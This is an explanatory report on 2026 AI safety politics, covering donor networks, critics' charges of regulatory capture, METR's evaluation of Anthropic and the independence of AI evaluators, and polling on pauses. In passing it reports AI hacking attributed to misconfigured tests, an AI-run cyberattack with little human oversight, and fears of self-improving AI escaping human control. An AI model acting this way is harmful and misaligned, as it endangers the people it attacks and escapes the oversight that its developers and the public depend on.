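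Congress is short of technical staff, and a fellow who understands AI is useful to an office whatever its politics. But a donor with strong views about AI was paying people to advise the legislators who would regulate it, and voters had a right to know that. The same concern applied to the industry, since *Politico* reported that December that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for a separate group of AI fellows in Congress.

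Paul Christiano's career connects the AI companies, their evaluators and the government. He worked at OpenAI, founded the research centre that METR grew out of, and then headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now sits on OpenAI's board. According to Mother Jones, he is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. She previously worked at Open Philanthropy, where she helped decide which AI safety researchers got grants.

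Anthropic has similar links. Its president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined the company in January 2025. Amanda Askell, an early employee, was once married to William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. She told *Wired* that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that it was "not a theme of the organization". *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) points out that the company has also hired people from the Biden administration, including Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly. Kelly had run the AI Safety Institute.

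Wilcox also objects that Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows at the *Guardian* and *Fast Company*. This funding is reasonable to disclose to readers, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a story.

These ties matter most for METR, because the public relies on it to judge the companies independently. According to Mother Jones, METR disclosed in May that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to people who work at AI companies. It also said that none of its employees had shares in Anthropic when it studied the company's research. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not the discomfort of publishing bad news about friends. Critics could also point out that several bills would require outside evaluators, which would give organisations like METR more work and authority because much of the relevant expertise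 is in this small circle.

Amuse on X cites Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as an example of the network in action. The *Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted his thread. The first three people to share the thread with their own comments, all within 15 minutes, were Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Tallinn's fund had recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025 and more than $2m for the AI Futures Project. Amuse on X also cites $1.635m for the AI Policy Institute, but Wildeford works for the AI Policy Network, which is a different organisation.

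The newspaper's story shows that someone had briefed a reporter, but people with news often do that. The quick response suggests that Coxon's thread spread first through people who work on AI safety, and he has said a group chat of about ten people helped. But when acquaintances share a post, that is not evidence that a donor arranged it, and Amuse on X concedes that "no document shows Tallinn directing a post".

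Tallinn's investment in Anthropic also fits badly with the idea that he controls these groups, since he would have little reason to fund criticism of the company. Calvin has become one of its most persistent critics, and researchers at the AI Futures Project think Dario Amodei's proposed rules are too weak.

A 2024 survey of effective altruists is further evidence for a single camp. According to Forlini, about 70% of respondents leaned left, 75% were white and 68.8% were male, with an average age of 32.4. The respondents were volunteers recruited largely through the movement's own channels, so the survey probably underrepresents people only loosely attached to the movement. Effective altruists also overlap only partly with AI safety advocates. The survey makes it likely that people in this network have similar politics, but it can't show that their politics explain their views on AI.

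### The quarrel with Anthropic

The advocates and Anthropic did not appear to act as one camp in November 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an $81.3bn share sale that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* The day before, some of the best-known people in AI safety had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*.

In a three-sentence statement, the signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could "concentrate power and escape human control" but is racing to build it first. They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They call on people to reject "its reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

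The safety signatories include Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of FLI, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and the leaders of ControlAI and PauseAI. People who think these advocates are badly wrong also signed, including Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos; Gary Marcus, who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence; and Émile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism. Other signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the programmer George Hotz and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf.

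The Center for AI Safety says in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it joined a "rare coalition". But Constantin (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, reports that the Center organised the statement, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center. The Center complains that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and presents the same self-improvement it warns about as an advantage to investors. Mint adds that Anthropic's filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next.

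The signatories didn't have to agree about what governments should do, because the statement doesn't ask governments for anything. The phrase "self-serving regulation" covers opposite complaints. Hendrycks's group says Anthropic tried to weaken laws in California and New York. According to *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026), Verdon worries that Anthropic will lock other companies into safety requirements. Verdon has also accused Anthropic of being behind Jensen Huang's removal from Nvidia, which no public evidence supports. The statement is therefore weak evidence of a new alliance, but much better evidence that several leading safety groups don't regard Anthropic as their representative.

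Dellinger reports no reply from Anthropic, but Amodei had answered similar charges from Calvin in October. Calvin's list included deals for $500bn of computing power, the weakened pledges, and a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, that blamed Claude's hacking on misconfigured tests. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei's own list included Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, its delay of the Mythos model, its dispute with the Pentagon and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi thinks these decisions did require large sacrifices from Anthropic, though he suspects that other considerations forced some of them.

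The two sides also fell out over the draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated, which would have overridden some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised to revise the draft. He explained that the draft included preemption because some members of Congress won't support a bill without it, which is a usual kind of compromise in legislation. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that a company circulating a bill shows what it would settle for, and he thinks Anthropic would settle for far too little.

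### Why some groups didn't sign

Hendrycks said many AI safety groups had privately agreed with the statement but felt they couldn't sign it "without risking relationships or future funding". He concluded that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable".

He didn't name the groups, and as an organiser he had an interest in explaining why more people hadn't signed. The published list is consistent with what he said, since nobody on it gives METR, Redwood Research, Encode or Coefficient Giving as an affiliation. But people can decline to sign for other reasons. Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for open-weights models, told his followers that he thinks Anthropic is seeking power but found the wording too strong.

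The fear of losing money is at least plausible. Anthropic's founders and early employees became extremely rich that week, and some of them care about AI safety. Amodei's list of costly decisions also included a contribution of 5% of stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, it was worth about $75bn at the share sale price, about 75 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Even if very little of it reaches AI safety groups, a small non-profit would hesitate to insult the donor.

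Hendrycks claims that people kept quiet about their distrust of Anthropic because of money. Critics who see a single camp can cite that silence, but if he is right, the field is less united than it looks from outside, and the groups that depend least on Anthropic's goodwill are the ones that will say so. The public should then also discount praise for Anthropic from groups that hope for its money.

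### Would a pause help?

People who worry about AI also disagree about whether stopping it would make anyone safer. The Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on this in September 2023, six months after FLI's letter. Nora Belrose, a researcher who studied the inner workings of language models, argued that a pause would probably backfire. Holly Elmore, who now runs PauseAI US, argued for campaigning publicly for a pause instead of relying on influence inside the companies.

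One of the best arguments against a pause is that developers could make a sudden jump in capability when it ended. Suppose governments stop large training runs for two years, but researchers keep finding more efficient methods. At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI estimates, the same chips could by the end do what would have taken nine times as many at the start. A sudden jump would give developers less chance to notice problems than many small steps would. The pause would also have put companies that obeyed it at a disadvantage to any that didn't.

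Supporters of a halt can answer part of this objection by proposing to restrict research as well, as MIRI does, or to lift the limits gradually. But restricting research requires much more intrusive government, and lifting the limits gradually requires governments to keep control of the timetable after years of pressure from companies. The objection applies most strongly to a short pause with a fixed end date.

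The best argument for a pause is that companies are learning how to make AI more powerful faster than anyone is learning how to control it. If they continue, they may build a system that nobody can correct before researchers know how to make it safe. The extra time matters because, unlike most mistakes, this is one people couldn't repair. Opponents reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study. This is true up to a point, but researchers still can't explain much of what happens inside models that companies released years ago, so they would have plenty to study during a pause.

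Whether to support a pause therefore depends a lot on what is slowing safety research down. A pause looks good if researchers mostly lack time, but it mostly postpones the danger if they can only learn what they need from models that don't exist yet.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, opposes a pause on political grounds, even if the risks are as high as its supporters think. He expects campaigns for a pause to fail and make AI politics worse, so that more modest safety measures become harder to pass. PauseAI's supporters could reply that a radical demand makes moderate ones look reasonable. The events of September 2026 fit both views, because the White House attacked everyone who wanted a slowdown but signed a voluntary safety accord within weeks.

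Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a lot to spread fear of advanced AI. But in 2026 he pointed out that everyone alive today will die without some radical improvement in medicine, which superintelligence might provide. A long delay would therefore also lead to deaths. His argument is strongest for people who mainly count those alive now, since anyone who also counts everyone who could be born later will accept a long delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Many effective altruists do count future people, which may be one reason so many of them want to slow AI down.

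### Is there a hidden plan?

Critics make two versions of this charge: that people who ask for transparency or testing are secretly working towards a ban, and that they want control of AI for themselves.

Some groups say publicly that they see modest laws as a step towards a halt. The staged version of MIRI's treaty begins with transparency. ControlAI asks politicians only for binding rules, but it has published its plan for a 20-year prohibition. A politician who supports ControlAI's request without looking up the plan may be surprised later, so the group would do well to mention the plan in every meeting.

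Amodei also moved from transparency laws to much stronger demands within the year, but he still opposes a halt. In a 2025 paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, Hendrycks proposed that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such project. The proposal is alarming, but it isn't a moratorium. A critic who treats every transparency bill as the start of a ban would therefore be wrong about some of the most prominent people involved.

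The 2023 LessWrong post that accused people in AI safety of cowardice is some evidence that some of them were hiding their views, but outsiders can't tell from it which people were, or how many.

The Dossier claims that "doomers" of all kinds agree that they should be in charge, and that they want a small number of approved developers supervised by their friends. But it also says that most of them are sincere, and that "we aren't witnessing a secret conspiracy" because the debate is public. The charge is better for being about what their policies would do, which readers can check.

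After the MisAnthropic Statement, The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* divided the camp into those who want Anthropic to win the AI race and those who want to end the race. According to the article, both sides would transfer power from ordinary people to a central authority. It cites MIRI's plan to put AI chips in monitored facilities and a proposal by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, for an international consortium that would run "the world's only artificial general intelligence project".

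The Dossier is right that these proposals would concentrate power, and a single global project would do so enormously. People who fear that a company might dominate the world should have to explain why a consortium wouldn't. But governments or an international body would hold that power, and MIRI and ControlAI wouldn't run either. People from the safety network might well get jobs there, as Christiano did at the AI Safety Institute, but governments could dismiss them, so they would be far from having "unlimited power".

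The article is less accurate in claiming that both sides fiercely oppose open models. Hugging Face, where Wolf is chief science officer, exists largely to distribute them. Wolf signed the statement that The Dossier attributes to a "shutdown faction", and so did Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible.

### What they agree about

Advocates of AI safety form a community. They share donors and friends, and most believe that AI could kill everyone or take control away from humanity. As a result, a warning can spread among them within minutes, and some are reluctant to criticise one another. Critics are right to want grants, job offers and marriages within the community disclosed, especially when the people involved evaluate AI models or advise legislators.

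However, they don't all demand the same things. Some want a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, some want compulsory tests, and some think a pause would make things worse. They also disagree about whether to trust Anthropic, but this doesn't divide them along the same lines as the question of a halt. Hendrycks has proposed deterrence instead of a moratorium, but he organised the attack on the company. Evan Hubinger still works at Anthropic, yet he endorsed Coxon's warning 83 minutes after it appeared and put the chance of human extinction within the decade at more than 10%.

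The community may become more uniform as its funding grows. Coefficient Giving expects its AI safety commitments to nearly triple in one year, and Anthropic's new shareholders could give away more than any existing donor. If groups that take this money stop criticising their donors, the charge that they are a faction will be much harder to rebut than it was in 2026.

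## Are the warnings a way for large companies to shut out competitors?

Regulation can help the companies it regulates. Suppose a new law costs every AI developer $5m a year in auditors, lawyers and paperwork. A company with revenue of $10bn would spend 0.05% of it on complying. A start-up with revenue of $20m would spend 25%, and might close. If the start-up would otherwise have grown and taken $50m a year from the large company's profits, the law would leave the large company $45m a year better off. So a company's support for a rule that costs it money doesn't prove that it is acting in good faith.

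A law that exempts small firms puts large companies at a disadvantage instead. If it applies only to companies with revenue above $500m, those companies bear the whole cost of complying.

Bruce Yandle, who had worked as a regulatory economist in the US government, described the politics of rules that restrict competition in 1983. His example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. Marc Andreessen borrowed Yandle's labels for his 2023 essay on AI.

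The two groups don't have to conspire or even speak to each other. Bootleggers do best when the Baptists are sincere, because sincere people are more persuasive. So someone can believe a warning, a large company can profit from the rule that follows, and the rule can still be a good one, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Who makes the charge?

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a talk called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". According to Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve*, he said he was scared because he was so optimistic about how far AI could advance. Later that month David Sacks responded by accusing Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state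 laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

Andrew Ng made a similar charge in October 2023, when he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun said much the same about Anthropic in November 2025, just after the company reported a cyberattack that AI carried out with almost no human oversight. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that he thought companies were using questionable studies to get rules that would shut out open models.

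In June 2024 Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, organised a letter from start-ups warning that California's SB 1047 would undermine competition. People can test that claim about the bill's effects without knowing anyone's motives, and the bill's $100m training-cost threshold addresses most of the concern.

Ng and LeCun's version of the argument is harder to answer than Sacks's. A revenue threshold protects start-ups, but not a large company that publishes its models, as Meta did when LeCun worked there. A strict release rule like SB 1047's burdens open developers more than closed ones, so it could help Anthropic and OpenAI compete against another large company without affecting start-ups.

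### Is the danger advertising or a distraction?

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about runaway AI development, rejects all of these charges. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) also describes two variants that don't involve shutting anyone out. In one, companies advertise their AI by calling it dangerous, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to help a business. In the other, companies talk about extinction so that newspapers have less space to cover plagiarism and water use.

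The advertising theory has some support. Anthropic told investors that its models help to build their successors, which is also one of the dangers it warns about. But the company didn't exaggerate this in its public risk report in August 2026, which said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

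A company that used danger as advertising would have rounded up, but Anthropic may have had a less flattering reason to round down. Its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, with an early warning threshold before it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Nothing public shows that this affected Anthropic's wording, but a company can have reasons to play down a danger as well as to play it up.

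In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who saw headlines about AI catastrophes became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which they still considered more pressing. The experiments are good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and can pass only a few bills. An AI ethics scholar could still reasonably complain that talk of extinction crowds out other subjects in Congress.

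### Did the companies invent the fear?

Alexander first argues that experts with no ties to the large AI companies are just as worried as those who work there. He cites the AI Impacts survey and people who left these companies. Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2m in shares.

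The survey shows that the fear is common among people who own no shares in Anthropic, so the companies can't have simply made it up for their own benefit. It doesn't show that outsiders are as worried as insiders, because few employees of the leading companies seem to have answered.

This doesn't refute Yandle, however. A company could still be a bootlegger, using many respected scientists' fear of superintelligence to lobby for a response that suits its business. Ruling this out requires looking at what the company lobbied for.

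Alexander's second argument is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He links to a 62-page record of a discussion in October 2013 between Dario Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. Amodei didn't work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

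These statements are very hard to explain as a plan to protect a market that didn't exist. They are the best evidence that Amodei's fear is real. Albergotti, a technology journalist whose job involves being suspicious of companies, also thinks that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it", though that is one reporter's impression.

A founder's sincerity doesn't guarantee that the company will act on the founder's beliefs, though. Alexander retells a story from the *New Yorker* about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman kept returning to the questions "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" According to Alexander, Brockman's side usually won such arguments. OpenAI therefore had both a Baptist and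 something like a bootlegger, and someone who knew only what Amodei believed would have badly mispredicted what the company would do.

Sincere people can also convince themselves that what is good for their company is good for everyone. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned but calls the company hypocritical. He thinks it benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve, because "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". On this view, talking about safety helps Anthropic by making its own work acceptable, even if no law ever restricts its competitors.

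Alexander's third argument is that such a corporate plot would be "incredibly dumb". This is a good argument, because a company that wants mild protection from its rivals takes a huge risk by telling voters that its product may kill them. Voters may then prefer the Sanders-Casar bill, which could dissolve the company. The warnings have also made Anthropic an enemy of the White House.

But this is his weakest argument, because the warnings plainly haven't ruined the business. Anthropic held its huge share sale only two months after Amodei's essay. Companies also sometimes make bad decisions, and a firm might benefit commercially from its warnings without having planned to.

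### What have the companies lobbied for?

Capture can mean rules that keep competitors out, as Sacks alleges, or rules too weak to constrain the industry. For a 2024 paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the interviews, the experts described companies influencing which issues reach the agenda, and in 10 they described companies influencing academic research. These are the opinions of a small group and predate most of the current bills, but they suggest that anyone looking for capture should check for both kinds.

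OpenAI has both supported and opposed regulation. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license the most capable models. Licensing can keep new competitors out of a market, so critics had good reason to be suspicious, although he also said the rules shouldn't hold back small companies or open-source projects. A month later, *TIME* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. By May 2025, Altman was telling the Senate that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released a model. His reversal is strange if licensing was meant to protect OpenAI from competitors, since it had many more of them by then.

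SB 1047's strict duties gave large companies an even better opportunity to shut out competitors, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Most of the technology industry also fought New York's RAISE Act, which Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* describes as "attracting fierce opposition". Most of the largest AI companies did not act as if these bills would protect them from competition.

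The industry has worked much harder for preemption. In October 2025 the writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht suggested that safety advocates accept broad preemption in return for federal rules on frontier AI, even if this meant abandoning allies who care about jobs or child safety. The deal would have been an open version of Yandle's coalition. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* opposed the idea, partly because it would "prove critics right" that safety advocates are too close to industry. No such deal has become law.

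Anthropic's requests are more mixed than those of its rivals. Its endorsement of California's SB 53 is poor evidence for Sacks's charge, because the law's heaviest duties fall on firms with revenue above $500m, a group that includes Anthropic and almost no start-ups. Anthropic also circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state laws, which looks more like an attempt to get weaker rules.

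The request for a crackdown on distillation fits the charge best. People who distill Claude, by training their own models on its output, can end up competing with Anthropic without having paid for most of the research. A crackdown might also help safety if the copies lack Claude's safeguards, but it would protect Anthropic's revenue even if every fear about superintelligence proved false.

Amodei's proposed waiting period before new models can help with AI research is harder to judge. Suppose Anthropic is 90 days ahead of a rival. If both have to wait 90 days, Anthropic stays 90 days ahead. If only the company with the most capable model has to wait, the rival catches up. Amodei wants the rule to apply to powerful models in general, so it might preserve the current ranking, though it would also delay the leading company's sales.

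The effect on competition also depends on how much safety rules cost. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an earlier estimate by Alexander that the rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. On a $1bn training run, that is $10m to $20m, which a large company could afford. If a start-up had to pay the same amount, the cost of a $20m run would rise by 50–100%. Alexander's estimate is therefore reassuring about the race with China, but not about competition, unless the law exempts small firms.

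Exemptions can also lose their effect over time, because a threshold of 10²⁶ operations stays the same while computing gets cheaper. If the price fell by 30% a year (another invented figure), a training run that costs $100m today would cost about $17m in five years, and a medium-sized start-up could afford it. In California the start-up would still be exempt from the heaviest duties, which depend on revenue, but a law that used only a computing threshold would gradually become the barrier that critics fear.

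### Can outside evaluators settle it?

Much of this argument would matter less if people could verify the companies' claims about the danger for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most ambitious attempt to check those claims, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

METR saw far more than outsiders normally do. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it received test scores for unreleased models, data about training and internal staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

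METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered.

The public evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa notes that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. That range runs from almost no change to Anthropic making a year's worth of its earlier progress in about four months. METR settled on roughly two partly because of evidence that readers can't see, and its team wasn't unanimous. It admitted that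 readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons are plausible, but either one would lead Anthropic to hide the same pages, so outsiders can't tell whether it was protecting the public or its lead. One solution would be to show the full report to officials who don't compete with Anthropic, and thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena it.

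### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the evaluator METR is not a meaningful check. METR shares a research centre in Berkeley with some employees of AI labs, and Gyges argues that many of its staff would have to withdraw if they followed the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. He also thinks METR has too few staff and too little authority. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others have attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism.

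Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the firm they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR arguably fails the operational part of that standard. It takes no payment, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a longer standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, tests it on a made-up case. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and leaves to start an evaluation group with money from the charity of their father, who has invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 has gaps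 at nearly every point in this case, including pending job offers and donors' undisclosed stakes. METR's updated policy is stricter about job offers.

He also points out that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose when a competitor owns part of them but doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling them. If a law made outside evaluation compulsory and adopted a standard like this, a start-up might have to show its unreleased models to an evaluator controlled by a rival.

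METR has acted more independently than its critics' account of its incentives would predict. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and said publicly that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's criticism of the August report was also unwelcome. The headline finding in November is a much weaker test of independence, because a finding of fast progress suited almost everyone. The finding supported METR's worries and Amodei's call for pacing, and it may have appealed to investors two weeks before the share sale.

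The terms of access have improved, but the companies still set them. Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks under the terms it announced in October for METR's embedded team. It can require only narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Customer data and the design of the models remain off limits. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's approval to publish.

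OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

### When a rule helps big companies

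Even if a rule helps large companies, it may be worth having. Drug trials are so expensive that small firms often sell their promising drugs to large ones, yet few people want to take untested medicine. Similarly, tests of whether AI models can help make biological weapons could be worth requiring if the danger is real, even though Google can afford them more easily than a small company can.

Bootleggers usually make the details of a law worse. In 1977 environmentalists and producers of dirty coal from the eastern United States both supported changes to the Clean Air Act that in effect made new power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned cleaner coal from the West. The environmentalists were right that sulphur pollution was harmful. But the law made cleaning the air more expensive than it needed to be and protected the companies that sold the dirtiest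 coal.

Legislators can reduce this kind of damage without deciding whether Amodei is sincere. They could keep revenue thresholds, pay for small companies' tests and prevent competitors from controlling evaluators. They could also judge each of the companies' proposals separately. A legislator who distrusts Anthropic could support its proposed waiting period for new models and still vote against the crackdown on distillation it proposes.

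## Is strict AI regulation a partisan cause?

The White House presents AI safety as a cause of left-wing effective altruists. Most effective altruists lean left, but they are a tiny share of the Americans who want AI regulated. The parties' leaders are far apart on AI regulation, but their voters are much closer together. The election money went to both parties.

### Sanders and Bannon

On 15 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought nearly 300 people to Washington for its Pro-Human Assembly. Senator Bernie Sanders spoke, followed directly by Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Both attacked the power of technology "oligarchs" and wanted urgent legislation to slow AI, according to the Hindustan Times.

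WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) shows that the two men agreed about little else. Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He also hoped that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a pause on advanced AI when they met the following week. Bannon wanted to curb any exchange of chips, technology or knowledge with China and to send home Chinese nationals in American labs. "We're not doomers," he said, but he didn't want to give the companies "carte blanche".

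Sanders and Bannon could both support a law that forces American companies to test their models, but they could hardly support the same treaty, because Sanders's plan depends on China's cooperation and Bannon's plan would make that cooperation much less likely. Voters are divided in a similar way. In a May 2026 poll (Fox News, 2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

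### Where the parties' leaders stand

The Democratic leaders in Congress, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, called in September for urgent action, a phrase that could cover almost anything from incident reports to a ban. The day after the Assembly, Senator Elizabeth Warren went further and backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

The day before the Assembly, three other senior Democrats, Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi, endorsed Project Blueprint, which aims to rebuild the party's ties with technology companies and promote what Harris called "sensible" oversight. The venture capitalist Ron Conway funds the project. He had also given money to Leading the Future, the super PAC that helped weaken state AI laws.

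House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said he supported guardrails but wanted AI labs to "self-police". He argued that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, the United States would lose the race to China. The House still planned to vote that week on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to protect households from higher energy costs caused by data centres.

Some Republicans want much more regulation than Johnson does. Josh Hawley co-sponsored the compulsory-testing bill, which the Hindustan Times calls the toughest of the main regulatory bills. Jay Obernolte co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Senate Republican leader John Thune is one of the negotiators of the Senate's own bill. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. None of these bills would halt AI development in general.

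Strict regulation has sponsors in both parties, but the demand for a halt comes mostly from the left of Congress. That demand may spread. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the pro-regulation group Public First, predicted that every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 would support "a pause of some kind". He has an interest in predicting this, because candidates who believe him will want his group's support.

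Carson also thinks advocates will have to compromise with Republicans on how easily the government could shut down a model, and on whether a bill should cover only dangers such as biological weapons or also legal liability and children's use of chatbots. Democrats would probably find a narrow bill harder to sell to their voters, who have many other complaints about AI.

### Do voters want a halt?

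Few pollsters offer a halt as one of several options, but the AI Policy Institute did in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute is an advocacy and research group that Amuse on X lists among the recipients of Jaan Tallinn's money. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and made them choose between two policies at a time.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
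|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would have prohibited systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Support for it rose from 21% to 63% when the alternative was no rules instead of safety standards. A campaigner for a halt could honestly quote the higher figure, and an opponent the lower one. The lower figure is a better guide to what voters want because Congress could pass safety standards rather than choose between a ban and no rules. Still, a fifth of likely voters is a substantial minority.

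In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, which is close to the demand in FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Only 21% prefer a ban to safety standards, partly because the two proposals differ, since a system could be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But the wording must also matter. People tend to agree with a statement that a pollster reads to them, especially if the pollster mentions no drawbacks, and disagreeing with this one sounds like asking for AI that nobody can control.

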